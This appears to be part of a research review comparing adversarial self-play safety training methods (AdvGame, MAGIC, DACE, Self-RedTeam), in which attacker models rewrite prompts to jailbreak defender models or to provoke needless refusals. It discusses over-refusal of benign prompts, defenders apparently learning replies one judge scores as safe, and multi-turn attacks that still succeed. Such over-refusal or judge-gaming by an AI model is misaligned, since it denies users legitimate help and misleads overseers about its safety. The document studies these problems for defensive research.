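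AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal. Paulus and colleagues swap the defender's goals for harmful and benign prompts and give them to the attacker. On a harmful seed, the attacker wins with the rewrite that draws the more compliant reply, and on a benign seed, with the one that draws the more evasive reply. It therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of prompt for the other. If its reward were the opposite of the defender's, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad reply to either kind of prompt. That would teach the defender little about telling the two apart.

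Rewrites that change the seed's meaning automatically lose to those that keep it, and the defender doesn't train on them. For harmful seeds, the judge ranks replies that engage with the topic and offer safe information above flat refusals, an approach similar to OpenAI's safe-completions.

The results differed sharply between two models:

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
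|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 6.4 |
| Successful HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 7.4 |
| Successful Do Anything Now attacks | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 42.0 |
| Jailbreak-style benign prompts answered | 100.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| XSTest safe prompts answered | 82.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 88.0 |

Qwen became much safer while losing less than six points on either benign test. Llama lost 29 points on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks but gained almost four on XSTest. If XSTest had been the only benign test, AdvGame would have appeared to reduce over-refusal on Llama.

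Signal detection theory helps interpret the Llama result. If every safe reply to a WildJailbreak attack counts as a refusal, Llama's *d′* between these attacks and jailbreak-style benign prompts was about 2.0 before training and about 2.0 afterwards. On this rough measure, the model became more willing to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak, without getting better at telling which ones were harmful. Qwen ended with a *d′* of about 3.0. (Its starting value has no finite estimate, because it refused none of the benign prompts.)

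Paulus and colleagues blame Llama's attacker, which was also a Llama model. Qwen's attacker was a Qwen model, which they consider the stronger base model. Making a benign request look like a jailbreak is hard, so a weaker attacker may rarely produce the prompts that the defender needs to train on. In their learning curves, compliance was also higher on the attacker's prompts than on the validation prompts, which fits this explanation. But they did not test it by training Llama against the Qwen attacker. They suggest adding varied jailbreak-style benign prompts to the training data, which would combine the game with a fixed set of contrast prompts.

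The training algorithm also mattered. With a different preference loss, Llama answered 78.8% of the jailbreak-style benign prompts at almost the same attack success rate (6.3%). With GRPO, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded, but Llama answered only 45.6% of those benign prompts. Since changing the loss raised the share of benign prompts answered by nine points, a weak attacker can't be the whole explanation for the over-refusal.

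### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses two models but updates them in turns. The researchers found that an ordinary chat model often refused to rewrite harmful prompts, so they first gave the attacker a round of supervised training that included adversarial versions of 20,000 benign prompts. This training may help explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost only 2.4 points on jailbreak-style benign prompts with MAGIC, although MAGIC differs from AdvGame in many other ways.

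The defender gains or loses 1 point for the harmfulness of its reply and 0.5 points for refusing or answering correctly. This gives four typical outcomes:

| Seed and reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful seed, refusal | 1.5 |
| Harmful seed, harmful answer | −1.5 |
| Benign seed, harmless answer | 1.5 |
| Benign seed, refusal | 0.5 |

A harmful answer loses three points and a needless refusal loses one, so the nominal harm weight is 3. But MAGIC trains with GRPO, which cancels such multipliers, as Han found. A prompt that draws two refusals and two answers therefore changes the model equally whether it is harmful or benign. If all the sampled replies to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt has no effect. GRPO thus acts as a form of hard-example mining for both harmful and benign prompts, because it drops those the defender always gets right, although it also drops those the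 defender always gets wrong.

A weakness of the published reward is that it labels a prompt as harmful or benign according to the seed, but doesn't reward the attacker for keeping the seed's meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request, the defender gets 0.5 points for a helpful answer and 1.5 for a refusal, so training favours the needless refusal. The attacker also gains from the rewrite, because its reward is the opposite of the defender's. It is unclear how often this happened. Self-RedTeam avoids the problem by labelling the rewritten prompt, and AdvGame avoids it by discarding rewrites that change the meaning.

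### DACE

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, November 2026) builds on MAGIC and addresses two problems that can arise as the models train against each other. The attacker may converge on a few rewriting styles that work, and the defender may lose its ability to handle older attacks.

To keep the attacks varied, DACE sorts rewrites into 120 combinations of topic and style and rewards rarely used combinations. To prevent forgetting, it stores successful attacks and replays some to the defender. An attack counts as successful if it draws an unsafe reply to a harmful seed or a refusal of a benign one, so the store can include attacks that cause either mistake.

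DACE estimates how dangerous each stored prompt still is from the number of times it has succeeded (*s*) and failed (*f*):

$$\hat p = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

A new entry starts with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. Three failures in a row would lower it to 1/3, below the 0.45 threshold at which DACE deletes an entry. Older results gradually lose weight because the defender has changed since. To choose what to replay, DACE draws a random value from the probability distribution around each estimate and picks the prompts with the highest values. It therefore favours prompts that often succeed but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones. This brings training closer to a tail objective, since the prompts that cause the most defender failures are replayed most often.

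Yu and colleagues followed MAGIC's evaluation and reused its baseline results. The table leaves out Self-RedTeam on Llama because Wen and colleagues copied that result from the original paper.

| Model | Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks (%) | Jailbreak-style benign prompts answered (%) | XSTest safe prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 |
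| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2 | 98.0 | 90.4 |
| | MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 |
| | DACE | 6.8 | 99.4 | 94.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 58.3 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 40.2 | 99.2 | 92.4 |
| | MAGIC | 7.6 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| | DACE | 7.5 | 98.8 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 65.9 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| | MAGIC | 14.7 | 96.8 | 93.2 |
| | DACE | 11.8 | 96.0 | 89.4 |

DACE has the best results on Qwen2.5-7B, where attack success fell by 63 points with no loss of compliance on either test. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was about as safe as MAGIC and refused fewer harmless prompts. On Llama, compliance fell by 3.2 points on jailbreak-style prompts and 1.4 points on XSTest, both slightly worse than with MAGIC.

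The measured safety gains depend heavily on which model judges the replies. Both projects trained their defenders with rewards from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, and used the same classifier to score the Qwen models. On HarmBench's plain harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's harmful reply rate under Qwen3Guard was 25.0% before training, 1.9% after MAGIC and 0.9% after DACE. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 25.6%, 13.4% and 12.2%. The two judges gave similar rates for the original model but not for the trained ones, so the defenders may have learned to write replies that Qwen3Guard in particular rates as safe. Yu and colleagues report that DACE also outperformed MAGIC under two other judges.

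The trained models also remained vulnerable to kinds of attack that the training attackers didn't produce. Those attackers wrote only single messages. In one test, a separate system spread its attacks over several messages and tried ten strategies for each harmful request. At least one strategy worked for 94.9% of requests on the original Qwen2.5-7B, 85.4% after MAGIC and 79.1% after DACE. Similarly, AdvGame's Qwen defender resisted readable attacks much better than attacks that add meaningless text, which its attacker didn't produce. For benign prompts, the main results come from fixed test sets, so they don't show how often a determined search could still provoke refusals.

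### Conflicting results for Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of jailbreak-style benign prompts after Self-RedTeam training, but Paulus and colleagues reported 72.8%. MAGIC and DACE also give the 93.6% figure, but both took it from earlier papers, so the figure comes from a single measurement.

The 21-point gap between the two papers probably comes mostly from retraining the model, although the papers also used different judges. Liu and colleagues had not released their trained Llama model, so Paulus and colleagues trained their own with the published code. Scores were much closer when papers tested the same model. Liu and colleagues did release their trained Qwen2.5-7B, and its compliance on jailbreak-style benign prompts was 97.9% in the original paper, 98.4% in the AdvGame paper and 98.0% in the MAGIC paper. The judges also nearly agreed on the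 untrained Llama, at 98.4% and 98.8%.

The retrained Llama was also safer, with 11.5% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeding instead of 21.4%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas in the original paper it fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Liu and colleagues' own runs without the ordinary examples had a similar combination of fewer successful attacks, more refusals and less helpful answers. The retraining may have given those examples less influence, but random variation or other settings could also explain the results. Even the original paper reports a different compliance rate for the full method on Llama, 90.8%, in another table.

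The two papers also disagree about other defences. The table gives the percentage of benign prompts that Llama models answered. For latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, Paulus and colleagues tested released versions of Llama-3-8B, while Liu and colleagues report results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Jailbreak-style, Liu | Jailbreak-style, Paulus | XSTest, Liu | XSTest, Paulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
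| None | 98.4 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 84.4 |
| Self-RedTeam | 93.6 | 72.8 | 94.9 | 75.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 82.4 | 68.0 | 0.4 | 62.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 89.2 | 48.4 | 93.6 | 82.4 |

The two papers' XSTest scores for the untrained model differ by eight points, so scoring affects results more on that test. Latent adversarial training made Llama refuse nearly every safe XSTest prompt in one paper and little more than a third in the other. Such gaps make comparisons across papers unreliable. Comparing AdvGame's 69.9% with Self-RedTeam's published 93.6% would suggest that AdvGame lowers Llama's compliance by 24 points more than Self-RedTeam does. When Paulus and colleagues tested both methods, the difference was only three points.

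### Does attacking the benign prompts help?

None of the main ablations in the four papers isolates the effect of rewriting benign prompts. Isolating it would require a run in which the attacker rewrites only the harmful seeds and the defender receives the same benign seeds unchanged. Wen and colleagues came closest by testing several versions of MAGIC on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is the *d′* between WildJailbreak attacks and jailbreak-style benign prompts, estimated in the same rough way as for AdvGame.

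| Version | Successful attacks (%) | Jailbreak-style benign prompts answered (%) | XSTest safe prompts answered (%) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 1.9 |
| No attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 1.1 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary chat model as attacker | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 2.7 |

When trained without an attacker, the model refused half of the harmless prompts written like jailbreaks but almost none of XSTest's plainly worded harmless prompts. When trained with a frozen attacker, it complied with the harmless jailbreak-style prompts 42 percentage points more often, while the same share of attacks succeeded. Rewriting prompts clearly helped, and the benign rewrites are the likely reason, since they train the defender on harmless prompts with unusual framing. But the frozen attacker adds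 harmful and benign rewrites together, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Wen and colleagues also describe the version without an attacker as training on plain harmful prompts, so the benign data may have changed too.

Letting the attacker adapt helped less. Full MAGIC answered more benign prompts than the version with a frozen attacker, but it also let more attacks through. *d′* rose only from 2.5 to 2.7, so most of the difference on these prompts was a shift towards answering. AdvGame's comparison on Qwen2.5-7B found a clearer safety benefit. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time after training with an adapting attacker and 16.6% after training with a fixed one. The published comparison covers safety and general ability, but not refusals of benign prompts.

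In Self-RedTeam, adding the attacker made Llama answer fewer benign prompts. Without the ordinary examples, it answered 95.2% of jailbreak-style benign prompts after training on fixed prompts and 85.2% after training against the attacker. Attack success fell from 34.5% to 14.0%, and *d′* stayed at about 2.1.

One reason may be that the attack is weak on the benign side. Self-RedTeam rewards its attacker for refusals on benign seeds but instructs it to elicit harmful responses. AdvGame instead instructs its attacker to write a prompt that the defender will refuse. MAGIC's and DACE's attackers were tested on other models only with harmful prompts, and even there an attacker can get worse with training. After 300 training steps, MAGIC's attacks succeeded on four unfamiliar models 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker and 67.7% for DACE's. A similar decline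 on benign seeds would leave the defender with little practice on difficult harmless prompts.

Some separate evidence comes from Wu and colleagues' EvoRefuse experiment, which used an automated search to find benign prompts that models refuse. Training on these prompts reduced over-refusal more than training on other harmless prompts that look harmful, and it didn't weaken safety. However, most of the advantage was on prompts from the same generator. The search took place before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether continuing to search as the model changed would help further.
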